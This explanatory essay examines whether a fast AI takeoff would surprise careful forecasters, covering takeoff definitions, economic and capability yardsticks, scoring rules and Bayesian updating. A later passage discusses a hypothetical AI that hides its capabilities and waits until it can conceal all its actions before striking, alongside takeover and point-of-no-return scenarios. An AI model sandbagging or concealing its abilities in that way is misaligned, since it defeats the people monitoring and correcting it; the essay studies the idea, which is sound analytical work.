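# Would a fast AI takeoff surprise careful forecasters?

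## Speed, continuity and takeoff: what the terms mean

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI that does a minor share of human cognitive work to AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all of it. Guesses about how long it would take range from hours to decades. A careful forecaster here means someone who states probabilities, starts from base rates and past trends, and revises their forecasts when evidence comes in. Some writers think a fast takeoff would break those trends and surprise such a forecaster, while others think it would show in the trends years ahead.

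The answer matters because many plans for dealing with powerful AI depend on acting once the signs appear, and those plans fail if forecasters can't see the change coming in time. Scott Alexander explains the stakes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. If weaker systems transform the world first, researchers can test AIs somewhat below human level, governments can get involved, and nobody has to get everything right on the first attempt. If the change is sudden, researchers must finish the technical work on controlling AI beforehand, without trial and error, while conventional opinion still puts transformative AI thirty years away.

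The idea of a sudden takeoff is nearly as old as the computer. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably "not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) places this remark near the start of a timeline of such arguments. The statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. The paper defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could in turn design a better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

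Good's argument implies that machines would keep improving, but not how fast. Each round of redesign might take an afternoon or ten years. The argument also starts only once a machine has surpassed its designers, so it leaves open how weaker machines would affect the world before then. Most of the later dispute is about these two gaps. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of fast takeoff, debated the question on a blog. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, spread over decades, while Yudkowsky expected takeoff to last between a few hours and a few years. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend), took up the gradualist side in a 2018 essay.

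### Duration, continuity and surprise

In these arguments, "fast takeoff" has referred to several properties that vary separately. Duration is how much calendar time the takeoff takes. Continuity is whether some measure of progress stays on the curve it was already following; a jump off that curve is a discontinuity. An event is a surprise to a forecaster who had given it a low probability.

An epidemic in its early weeks can grow quickly without any jump and without surprising the people who study it. Cases double every few days, but along a curve that epidemiologists can draw in advance. In a written exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky called Covid "a nicely smooth process" with waves that were locally quite predictable.

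The steamship *Great Eastern* was a discontinuity in ship size. According to *Discontinuous progress investigation*, a set of case studies by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, it represented around 400 years of progress at the earlier rate. But it should not have surprised anyone who walked along the Thames in the 1850s, because it spent about four years under construction there. Nor did it lead to rapid further growth, since shipbuilders launched nothing longer for some four decades.

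Britain's industrialisation was slow, and it appears as a smooth exponential on the graph of national output reproduced in Alexander's essay. It would still have surprised Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population growth would prevent any lasting gain in living standards. Living standards rose over the following century, though output did not jump in any single year.

Continuity also depends on what one measures. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, though researchers can observe it only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a third-tier journal reporting an improvement on some benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, everything in society changes. A forecaster who found the right scale would see a straight line on a logarithmic graph, while one who tracked effects on daily life would see almost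 nothing and then a sudden jump.

Growth can also fall between a smooth curve and a jump. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses "continuous, but fast" for growth that follows a single steep law throughout. It reserves "discontinuous" for a switch to a new mode of growth, which would appear as a step in either capability or its rate of change. This report uses the term more narrowly, for a jump in the measure itself. A sudden change of slope produces no jump on the day it happens, but a few years later it can make an extrapolation just as wrong.

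### Three yardsticks

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence: decades or centuries for slow, months or years for moderate, and minutes to days for fast. This classification leaves out AI's effects before it reaches human level, where much of the disagreement now lies. In this report, a takeoff is fast if it takes months or less, or if it comes before weaker AI has had any large economic effect. A takeoff can meet one condition without the other, so it is necessary to say which one is meant. A gradual takeoff comes after weaker systems have had large, visible effects.

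Christiano measures takeoff speed by economic growth. He expects a four-year doubling of world output to finish before the first one-year doubling begins, and likewise an eight-year doubling to finish before the first two-year one. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling means 100%. At present world output takes about 25 years to double. Daniel Kokotajlo, working with AI Impacts, applied the same fourfold rule to estimates of past world output and found only two apparent violations. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without ever having doubled in as few as 4,000 years before, and it probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The data for those millennia are sparse, so neither case is strong evidence against the rule.

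Modest differences in growth can change the result of this test. Christiano considers a case where AI labour substitutes perfectly for human labour, so total output is the sum of the two. If human output is 1 and AI output triples every year, the total first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from about 0.01 to 1 and the total from 1.01 to 2, just short of doubling. Ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference, so the takeoff barely counts as gradual. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling comes as AI output goes from 0.5 to 2. The total grew by only about half over the previous four years, so the takeoff counts as fast. Christiano has since acknowledged that some reasonable ways of measuring output will probably yield a fast takeoff and others a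 gradual one.

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy measures takeoff by what AI could do, whether or not anyone has put it to work. Davidson starts counting when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and stops when it could do the same for all of them, and he weights each task by its economic value in 2020. A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could do remotely or that the brain does. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes to their engineering and workflow, and could make them within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" also requires enough computing power to run the copies of the AI needed to replace the people now doing the work.

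Davidson admits that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes such as automated driving might bring AI to 5%, and by 50% the world might already have been transformed. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it goes to labour, so 20% corresponds to roughly $10 trillion a year if firms deployed AI wherever it was profitable. This yardstick is hard to apply because nobody has a good way to measure what share of tasks AI can perform, and the set of tasks in an economy keeps changing. GDP growth is far easier to measure, but Davidson notes that bottlenecks could keep it low while AI's abilities grow explosively. A set of slides on the same framework, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, separates "capabilities takeoff speed" from "impact takeoff speed".

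AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* measures the size of a jump by the number of years the previous trend would have needed to produce the same gain. A discontinuity is large if it exceeds a hundred years, and moderate if it is between ten and a hundred. If a measure has been growing at an annual rate *g* and reaches *x* when the trend predicted *x\**, the jump equals ln(*x*/*x\**) / ln(1 + *g*) years. A tenfold jump therefore equals about 78 years if the measure had been growing by 3% a year, but less than nine, too few to count as moderate, if it had been growing by 30%. Many AI measures already grow quickly, so an advance can have enormous effects and still amount to only a few years of trend.

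The result also depends on which curve one fits to the past data. AI Impacts examined the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876. Against straight or exponential trend lines, one measure of size had eleven moderate discontinuities and another had six. Neither measure had any against a particular hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate keeps rising.

### One growth path, measured three ways

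Suppose AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks at the start of year 1, and the share climbs steadily to 100% by the end of year 6. Scores on a yearly test of AI ability keep rising by the same number of points each year as in the decade before. But firms are slow to reorganise and regulators are slow to approve AI's use, so world output grows by only 3% a year through year 6. In year 7 the delayed reorganisations and approvals go through, and output doubles.

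This is a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, because world output first doubles within one year in year 7 and grows less than 13% in any four-year period before that. By Davidson's measure, the takeoff lasts six years, far longer than a few months. The yearly test score has no discontinuity, but world output does. At the trend rate of 3% a year, doubling would take about 23 years, so year 7 brings about 22 years of extra progress.

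In another scenario, the AI is the same but firms adopt it as it arrives, so output grows by 10%, 15%, 20%, 25%, 40%, 60% and then 100% in the seven years. This takeoff is gradual because output more than doubles over years 2 to 5, well before it doubles in a single year.

| Yardstick | Late adoption | Steady adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Four-year doubling of output before a one-year doubling | No (fast) | Yes (gradual) |
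| Time from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | 6 years | 6 years |
| Largest jump in the AI test score | None | None |
| Largest jump in world output, against the previous year's growth rate | About 22 years | About 2 years |

The last figure in the steady column depends on redrawing the trend every year. Someone who kept the old 3% line throughout would find a 22-year jump in year 7 there too. A forecaster who watched only the economy would have had several years of warning in the steady case and none in the other. A forecaster who watched the test scores would have seen the same line in both, but would still have had to work out what the scores implied for everything else.

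### The objection to economic output

Kokotajlo thinks late adoption, or something like it, is realistic enough that world output is a poor yardstick. He thinks people should care instead about the point of no return, when humans lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. AI's abilities would cause both that loss and faster economic growth, but the two might require different abilities and follow after different delays, so there is no particular reason for them to arrive together. A system could gain a decisive position before ordinary products built on similar technology had spread through the economy.

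Kokotajlo's historical parallel is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, while world output was still roughly on the path it had followed since antiquity. Growth picked up strongly only around 1850. Kokotajlo warns against leaning heavily on the analogy, and it is a loose one, but it shows that power can shift on a vast scale before growth accelerates. Economists have also found that steam engines, electric motors and computers raised productivity only after costly reorganisation, and that such technologies can even lower it at first.

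Yudkowsky goes further, saying in his exchange with Christiano that he expects "world GDP to stay on trend up until the world ends abruptly". He uses vaccines as an example of the delay. Scientists can already design one in a day, so doing it in an hour would gain very little, because approval and rollout take up nearly all the time. Christiano discussed Kokotajlo's argument with him and was not persuaded. He still expected output to accelerate before the point of no return, partly because AI products could go from development to use much faster than past products did. This factual disagreement about delays matters for warning, because if Kokotajlo is right, growth figures may not move in time to alert forecasters.

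### Why "slow takeoff" misleads

Older texts, including Christiano's, call a gradual takeoff "slow". Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, objects to this in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. For years, Raemon thought the phrase meant a takeoff that needs more calendar time, but the people using it meant a smooth takeoff, which may well be over sooner. Raemon predicts that policymakers will make the same mistake, and suggests using "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", instead.

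A simple example supports the complaint. Suppose world output doubles in eight years, then in four, then two, then one. This growth counts as "slow" under Christiano's test. Yet the four-year, two-year and one-year doublings together take only seven years, and if doubling times kept halving, all later doublings would fit into one more year.

Alexander argues in *Davidson on takeoff speeds* that if the "slow" and "fast" curves are drawn on the same axes, the slow one is higher at every point, since AI is already doing more at each date. Yudkowsky rejects that picture because it assumes that both curves reach superintelligence on the same date. On his graph, the slow curve begins to climb shortly before the fast one peaks, and reaches the top later. Replacing "slow" with "smooth" still leaves the length of the takeoff unspecified, since a smooth takeoff can also be very short. If superintelligence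 needed only about three times as much computing power to train as the first AI able to transform the economy, developers might get from that AI to superintelligence in a year just by building larger systems.

### Two instruments for tracking AI

Since growth figures may be slow to reflect AI progress, forecasters also track what AI models can do. One such measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates it by timing people on a set of tasks, running the model on the same tasks, and fitting a curve to how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a skilled human two hours, though the model may finish them in minutes.

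A capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The statistical method jointly estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, which makes it possible to compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the AI developer Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI. The units are arbitrary, and a ten-point gain doesn't correspond to a fixed change in jobs, economic output or danger.

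## What it means for a forecaster to be surprised

Forecasters can extrapolate trends in time horizons and capabilities indices, and a takeoff might follow those trends or depart from them. Either way, whether it surprises a particular forecaster depends on the probabilities they wrote down beforehand and how they arrived at them.

### How forecasters work, and how others score them

Many technology forecasts come from surveys of the people who build the technology. These surveys show what a field believes, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists some standard weaknesses. Answers shift with the wording of the question and with numbers the respondent has just seen, and the people who reply may differ from those who don't. Wording can have a large effect. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*,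 Yudkowsky cites a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. Asked when machines would have an even chance of being able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, they gave a combined answer of 121 years. A randomly chosen group was asked about every task instead, and their combined answer was 44 years.

Some researchers survey the same people more than once. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, see how the rest of the group answered, and answer again. The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly questions the same experts in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, so researchers can see who changed their mind and when.

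Forecasting tournaments measure how accurate their participants are, which ordinary surveys don't do. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran tournaments in which thousands of volunteers put probabilities on political and economic questions with clear deadlines, and his team scored them as the answers came in. The people with the best records became known as superforecasters. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an automated forecasting system, summarizes this line of research: the pooled predictions of a crowd often beat those of experts, superforecasters consistently beat the crowd, and even specialists often forecast poorly in their own field. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that recent studies use the term "superforecaster" for the accuracy that professional forecasters reach when researchers pool their predictions, which is well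 short of perfect.

Platforms such as Metaculus let anyone post a probability and revise it later, and combine the probabilities into a running forecast. An analyst can also build a trend model without a panel of forecasters, by fitting a curve to past data, extending it, and using the scatter of the data around the curve to estimate how likely any future value is.

These methods have earned their reputation on questions that come in large numbers, resolve within months, and resemble past events whose frequency forecasters can look up. Having many questions matters because a single outcome is little evidence about whether a probability was right. Suppose someone gives 1% to each of a set of independent events that actually happen 5% of the time. Over 20 questions, there is a 36% chance that none of the events happens and the mistake goes unnoticed. Over 100 questions, that chance falls below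 1%. A takeoff happens at most once, the answer may come too late to learn from, and people disagree about which past events it resembles. A good tournament record is still some evidence of good judgement about takeoff, but much weaker evidence than it is of good judgement about next year's elections.

Tournament organisers grade probabilities with a scoring rule. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Someone who said 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Under both rules, lower scores are better, and forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. A person who believes 70% can expect a Brier score of 0.21 by saying so, and 0.30 by rounding up to 100%.

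The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most over rare events. Suppose an event happens after one forecaster gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.01%. Their Brier scores barely differ, at 0.98 and almost 1.00. Their logarithmic scores, which measure surprise in bits when calculated in base 2, are 6.6 and 13.3. The logarithmic score is therefore better suited to a dispute about events that some people thought nearly impossible.

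Each bit of surprise corresponds to one halving of the probability, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit. An event with a probability of one third, which is about what Christiano gave to a fast takeoff, carries 1.6 bits. An event at 4% carries 4.6 bits, which is between the surprise of four and five heads in a row. One in 25 of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 4% should happen, so a single surprise of 4.6 bits is weak evidence that anyone made a mistake.

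The number of bits also depends on how finely the question divides up the possible outcomes. Someone who is certain that a breakthrough will come within fifty years, but has no idea when, gives 2% to each year. The year it comes will then carry 5.6 bits of surprise, even though this person never doubted the breakthrough would happen. Yudkowsky suspects that the best forecasters of past inventions would have said "Could be tomorrow, could be decades" both decades ahead and the day before. That forecast would have been right but useless as a warning. Bits of surprise are therefore most useful for comparing forecasters who answered the same question at the same time.

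### The claim in exact terms

The claim that a fast takeoff would surprise careful forecasters means that if one happens, they will have given it a low probability beforehand. The claim doesn't specify a date or imply that a fast takeoff is likely, so someone can accept it and still think that a fast takeoff will almost certainly never happen.

To test whether a fast takeoff would surprise careful forecasters, we have to specify how "fast" is measured, what probability counts as low, and how far ahead the forecast is made. A panel might give a fast takeoff a 3% chance five years ahead and a 60% chance one month ahead. The takeoff would then be a surprise relative to the five-year forecast, which is the one that matters for legislation and research programmes, but not relative to the one-month forecast, which leaves time for little except emergency measures.

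Surprise also depends on whose forecast is used. If nine members of a ten-person panel give an event a 2% chance, one gives it 60%, and the event happens, the surprise is 5.6 bits for the panel's median forecast, 3.7 bits for its average forecast of 7.8%, and 0.7 bits for the dissenter. It would be true both that forecasters were surprised and that one forecaster expected the event, but people who relied on the panel would have had no good way to know which member to believe.

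Three probabilities are easy to confuse: the probability of a fast takeoff, the probability of surprise given a fast takeoff, and the probability of a fast takeoff given a surprise. They can differ widely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a fast takeoff has a 10% chance of happening in some period and would surprise a certain panel 90% of the time. Suppose AI also surprises the panel in 30% of periods without a fast takeoff, perhaps by stalling or by succeeding at something nobody expected. In 1,000 such periods, the panel would be surprised in 90 of the 100 with a fast takeoff and in 270 of the 900 without one. Only 90 of those 360 surprises, or 25%, would come during a fast takeoff. So even if a fast takeoff would surprise almost everyone, it would be a mistake to treat each surprising year as the start of one.

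### Four sources of surprise

Chance can surprise a forecaster who has made no mistake. For example, someone who gives a fair die a one-in-six probability of landing on six has no reason to change that estimate when it does.

A forecaster may also have the right kind of model with a wrong parameter. Suppose someone correctly assumes that a measure of AI ability grows exponentially, but puts the rate at 30% a year when it is really 35%. After five years the true value is 21% above the forecast. The error grows slowly and visibly, and each new data point helps the forecaster correct the rate. A competent forecaster would also have allowed for a rate a few points higher or lower, so the outcome might still fall inside the stated range.

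Model error means that the assumed process was wrong. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* gives the example of someone extrapolating eighteenth-century technological progress into the nineteenth century without foreseeing the Industrial Revolution. More data of the same kind would not have helped and might have done harm, because a longer record of slow growth narrows the error band around the wrong curve and makes the forecaster more confident as the break approaches. The essay also notes that extrapolation depends on the choice of reference class. Hanson, for instance, sees economic history as a series of growth modes, each faster than the one before. Someone who extrapolates from that series is also following a trend, but can expect another change of mode.

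The fourth source is data that the forecaster could not see. *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa 2020), from AI Impacts, suggests that perhaps nobody knew the state of both the American and the German nuclear programmes when the first nuclear weapon exploded in 1945. Yudkowsky argues from cases like this that the date of an invention depends on what the best-informed people know, while everyone else judges the difficulty from their own, more ordinary knowledge. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi said he was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but three years later he oversaw the first one. By the last few months he had access to all the project's knowledge and could see how to do it, but Yudkowsky thinks that most outsiders probably still felt nuclear energy was fifty years away while the reactor was running.

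Fermi gave the chain reaction a 10% chance, so its success carried 3.3 bits of surprise, no more than an ordinary forecaster encounters every week. Yudkowsky's other main example is Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, though they flew two years later. Wright's remark can't be scored because it didn't include a probability. Both men were insiders, which helps Yudkowsky's case in one way, since outsiders were even less likely to foresee these inventions. But he chose these stories because they are striking, and they don't show how often inventions surprise people who give careful probabilities.

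Of the four, chance and wrong parameters are clearly part of ordinary forecasting, and a well-made forecast already leaves room for both. Model error is different in kind when the forecaster gave the true process no probability, because new data can then adjust the parameters of the wrong model but never lead to the right one. If the forecaster gave the true process some weight but too little, the mistake is more like a wrong parameter, since evidence can correct it. Hidden data is harder to classify. Forecasters can't uncover a secret by reasoning better, but they can widen their range to allow for the chance that someone has one.

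Korzekwa's main point is that a jump in a historical trend doesn't show how badly forecasters of the time would have done. With today's data, steamships' progress in crossing the Atlantic looks linear, and at that rate they would have needed 500 years to match the first transatlantic flight. Before flight, the same progress could have looked exponential, so someone extrapolating at the time would have been off by far fewer years. The second transatlantic telegraph cable was nearly as large an advance over the first as the first was over carrying letters by ship. But the first cable had worked extremely badly, and the second performed about as well as other good cables of its day. Anyone following the project would have asked how soon engineers could get a normal cable working, or who would pay for another expedition, rather than extrapolating from the earlier trend.

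### Two forecasters and one break

How surprised a forecaster is can depend heavily on whether they consider more than one model. In an invented example, forecasters predict whether AI progress, measured by some index, will run at double its usual rate next year. One forecaster uses only a trend model, in which the rate varies a little from year to year and a doubling has a 1% chance. If the rate doubles, the forecaster's surprise is 6.6 bits.

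Another forecaster puts two thirds on the same trend model and one third on a break model, under which AI has begun to speed up its own development and a doubling next year has a 50% chance. This forecaster's probability for the doubling is the weighted average:

2/3 × 1% + 1/3 × 50% ≈ 17%

If the doubling happens, the surprise is 2.5 bits. Both forecasters used the same data and trend line, so the difference of about four bits comes entirely from the second model.

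When the doubling comes, the second forecaster also has to decide how far to believe the break model. By Bayes' rule, the new odds between two hypotheses equal the old odds multiplied by the ratio of how likely the outcome was under each. Before the year begins, the odds are 2 to 1 against the break model. The doubling had a 50% chance under the break model and a 1% chance under the trend, so it was 50 times as likely under the break model. The new odds are therefore 50 to 2, or 25 to 1, in favour of the break model, and a single year of data has raised the forecaster's probability for it from about 33% to about 96%.

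The trend-only forecaster starts with zero weight on the break model, and multiplying that by 50 still gives zero. This forecaster can call the doubling a fluke or abandon the method, but no calculation within the method leads to the right conclusion. A forecaster who started with only 2% on the break model would still have been shocked by the doubling, at 5.7 bits of surprise, but would then have considered the two models about equally likely.

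In years when the rate doesn't double, the two-model forecaster's surprise is 0.27 bits, against 0.01 for the trend-only forecaster. The two-model forecaster's advantage when the rate does double is much larger, so they score better on average if the true chance of a doubling is above about 6%, and worse if it is lower. A forecaster who adds a break model to every question without good reason to believe in it will take many small losses and lose tournaments.

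A quiet year also counts against the break model. If the rate doesn't double, the weight on the model falls from 33% to 20%, because a quiet year had a 50% chance under it and a 99% chance under the trend. After three quiet years in a row, with the same probabilities each year, the weight would be about 6%. The weight falls because this break model implied that the doubling could come soon. A different break model might imply nothing unusual until AI can do most AI research by itself. Before that point, this model and the trend imply the same ordinary years, so the odds between them stay where they started, however many years pass. The starting weight then has to come from arguments about how AI research works rather than from the curve.

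### Can anyone expect to be surprised?

Some advice about takeoff tells people to expect a surprise. An event that a forecaster thought likely won't surprise them, but they can expect surprises without knowing which ones will come. A forecaster who gives a 5% chance to each of forty unrelated developments shouldn't expect any particular one, but should expect about two to happen, each carrying 4.3 bits of surprise. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* describes this kind of expectation. Its author missed crucial features of both the Covid pandemic and recent AI progress, and suspects that takeoff will bring another, which will look obvious afterwards. A forecaster could reasonably respond by widening their range of outcomes, but not by favouring a fast takeoff, since the missed feature could as easily slow things down.

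The harder part concerns changes of mind. If someone says "I give a fast takeoff 5%, but I expect to believe in it once the evidence comes in", they have a problem that Yudkowsky calls conservation of expected evidence. For any hypothesis H and any possible evidence E,

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

where P(H|E) is the probability of H given E. The left side is the present belief, and the right side is the average of the possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each one is. A coherent forecaster's beliefs can therefore have no expected drift. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a reference page on LessWrong, gives the textbook names for the rule, the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations. The two-model forecaster obeys it. There is a 17% chance that the weight on the break model rises to 96% and an 83% chance that it falls to 20%, and the average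 is the original 33%.

A forecaster can follow this rule and still predict the direction of their next change of mind. People often think the rule makes this impossible, a mistake the philosopher Joe Carlsmith corrects in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). The two-model forecaster should think it 83% likely that they will become more sceptical of the break. The less likely change in the other direction would be much larger, which balances this.

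Carlsmith also describes a case, which he credits to the researcher Katja Grace, where someone predictably grows more worried about something they think unlikely. A person in a boat is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign one mile ahead will say so. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them. Their risk of death is now 8%. There is an 80% chance that they will see no sign and the risk will rise to 10%, and a 20% chance that they will see the sign and the risk will drop to zero. A sceptic about fast takeoff might similarly believe that AI will probably become able to do AI research, and that this would probably go smoothly. Such a person should expect to become a little more worried as the early milestones pass.

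If a forecaster now gives an event probability *p*, the chance that good evidence will ever raise it to *x* times *p* is at most 1/*x*. Otherwise, the average of their possible later probabilities would exceed *p*. Someone who gives a fast takeoff 4% should therefore think it at most 10% likely that evidence will ever bring them to 40%. Similar reasoning applies to forecasters who are waiting for a sign. If a forecaster would give a fast takeoff 40% once AI began doing most AI research, and thinks there is an even chance of seeing that within five years, their present probability must be at least 20%, whatever they would conclude if the sign didn't appear.

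Carlsmith found this mistake in his own forecast. In an earlier report, he had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI systems by then at 65%. Together these figures implied that if such systems arrived, he would be about 92% confident of avoiding catastrophe. When he imagined facing machines that outclassed humans at science and strategy, he expected to be much more worried than that, and concluded that 5% had been too low. He blames a failure of imagination, in which an event feels unreal until it is close, even to someone who has long accepted in the abstract that it will probably happen.

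This argument works only if the later self deserves to be trusted. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen stated that assumption as a principle he called Reflection. Under this principle, if you learn that your future probability for some event will be *r*, your present probability should also be *r*. According to *Reflections on reflection* (1994), he defended it with a Dutch book argument, which holds that someone who breaks the principle will accept a series of bets over time that is sure to lose money. Critics replied with cases in which the future self is in no state to judge. The standard one is Ulysses, who knew that the Sirens' song would make him want to steer towards them, and had himself tied to the mast instead of adopting that wish in advance. Van Fraassen (1995) answers these critics without relying on the bets. In Carlsmith's more everyday example, someone with a fear of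 flying knows that a crash will seem much more likely once they are on board, and rightly ignores this when booking the ticket.

Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, takes the original principle to concern learning, meaning changes of belief for the better. On that reading, a forecaster can coherently predict a large average shift in their own opinions, without adjusting those opinions now to match, if they expect hype or panic to cause some of it. But anyone who says "I'll believe it when I see it" is treating the future observation as good evidence, so this exception doesn't apply to them.

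The rule also applies to people who are confident of a fast takeoff. Carlsmith recalls a conversation in 2018 in which someone worried about AI said he would accept empirical arguments for concern, but only theoretical arguments for comfort. If an alarming result would increase someone's confidence in a belief, the absence of that result has to reduce their confidence, at least slightly. An advocate of the threshold model can ignore quiet years without contradiction, but then can't count an impressive new AI system as support unless that system was less likely under the trend model.

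### Predicting other people's surprise

Conservation of expected evidence applies to one person's beliefs at a time, so Yudkowsky can consistently predict that a panel now at 3% will later move sharply upwards, just as an engineer can predict that the owners of a cracked bridge will change their minds about its safety. But predicting that forecasters will be surprised in a particular direction is less modest than telling them all to expect surprises, because it means claiming to know something they have missed.

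If that claim is public, forecasters can respond to it. A trend-only panel that hears the case for a break and gives the break model a weight of one third becomes a two-model forecaster. The same event then carries 2.5 bits of surprise instead of 6.6. The more persuasive the argument is, the less surprised its audience will be, so the claim is most likely to hold for forecasters who have not heard the argument or have rejected it. A careful forecaster who has heard it may still give a fast takeoff 2%, after concluding that the break model is implausible. If a fast takeoff then happens, the mistake will have been in how they weighed the argument, not in extrapolating trends.

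We can look for this disagreement before the event by asking for conditional forecasts. METR (2025) asked experts and superforecasters how likely a threefold acceleration in AI progress was, both outright and given various earlier findings. The experts thought the acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. Such answers show which observations would change a forecaster's probability and by how much, and the forecaster can't revise them after the event.

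Forecasters need to write their forecasts down because people will probably remember a fast takeoff as more foreseeable than it was. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky concedes that one will always be able to look back and find earlier systems that seem to lead up to the final one. Similarly, an almost-critical nuclear reactor existed about an hour before the first critical one. Whether people could recognize such forerunners as warnings early enough to matter depends on how AI develops, and the rules of probability can't settle it.

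## The argument that a fast takeoff would defeat trend projections

Yudkowsky thinks that hardly anyone would recognize the forerunners of a fast takeoff in time. He has made the case in pieces, chiefly in a 2013 technical report, a 2017 essay and the 2021 exchange with Christiano. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Smooth measures of AI progress, such as a model's prediction error or world output, don't tell us when a particular ability will arrive.
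2. General intelligence and self-improvement have thresholds, and a system just short of one can do far less than a system just past it.
3. Past the threshold, gains in intelligence lead to further gains, so they compound.
4. Companies, investors and governments don't reliably find the decisive step early or price it correctly, so intermediate products don't fill the gap.
5. Projections fitted to the years before the threshold therefore fail.

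Some of these steps could be wrong and the conclusion could still hold. Even if ability grew smoothly, forecasters might not know which point on the curve mattered. But a real threshold need not surprise anyone if investors had been funding weaker versions of the technology for years.

### Smooth curves and the abilities behind them

Language models learn to predict text, and their prediction error tends to fall smoothly as developers make them larger. In a comment reproduced in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Matthew Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend on one standard measure of this error. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied that no one could tell from the trend what the models would be able to do. Gwern argued that knowing a model that scores 0.95 is a toy and one that scores 0.90 is largely useless doesn't let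 anyone predict that a model that scores 0.80 will be useful.

Yudkowsky called the appeal to such curves a "shell game". In his view, people point to a smooth curve underlying an ability that improved in jumps, and then expect the next ability to arrive smoothly too. He accepted that someone could use the curve to predict the jumps, but only if they had watched AI develop on a few other planets and noted where on the curve each ability appeared.

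Christiano answered that he was happy to forecast the things people care about directly, such as the jobs AI does, the money people pay for it, or its score on any benchmark in use. He added that if these were the wrong measures, Yudkowsky should propose others. This is a good reply for anything people already test or buy, but it is weaker for an ability that nobody is tracking. Yudkowsky suggests that the decisive technology might begin as such an ability, with no big jump on existing tasks but much faster improvement on some task that few people were working on (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021).

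A capable AI might also distort the measurements. Alexander imagines an AI with the goal of destroying humanity and an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months. If it needs an IQ of 800 to build the necessary weapon, its best strategy is to wait a year and seem less capable than it is. Graphs of AI progress would then flatten just before the takeoff. Yudkowsky adds that hiding also has a threshold, since an AI would attempt nothing while it could conceal only 95% of its actions and would strike once it could conceal all of them. In Alexander's story, however, people have presumably already seen the AI reach an IQ of 200, which would warn them unless it had started hiding its abilities much earlier.

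### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's main evidence for a threshold in general intelligence is the small biological difference between chimpanzees and people. Yudkowsky (2013) writes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that humans have roughly four times as much cortex as chimpanzees and six times as much prefrontal cortex. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but less than 10% of the human effect on the world. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who could chip handaxes and outwit one another, and the same kind of brain could also build nuclear power stations. He infers that some small changes to a mind's design improve its performance in many fields at once.

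Bigger brains don't always bring such jumps. Alexander notes that the number of neurons also roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, with no comparable result. Yudkowsky reads the growth of hominid brains as a sign that extra brain tissue had become more useful, presumably because the wiring had improved. He also sees no sign that evolution was hitting diminishing returns, since the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admits this comparison is heavily oversimplified.

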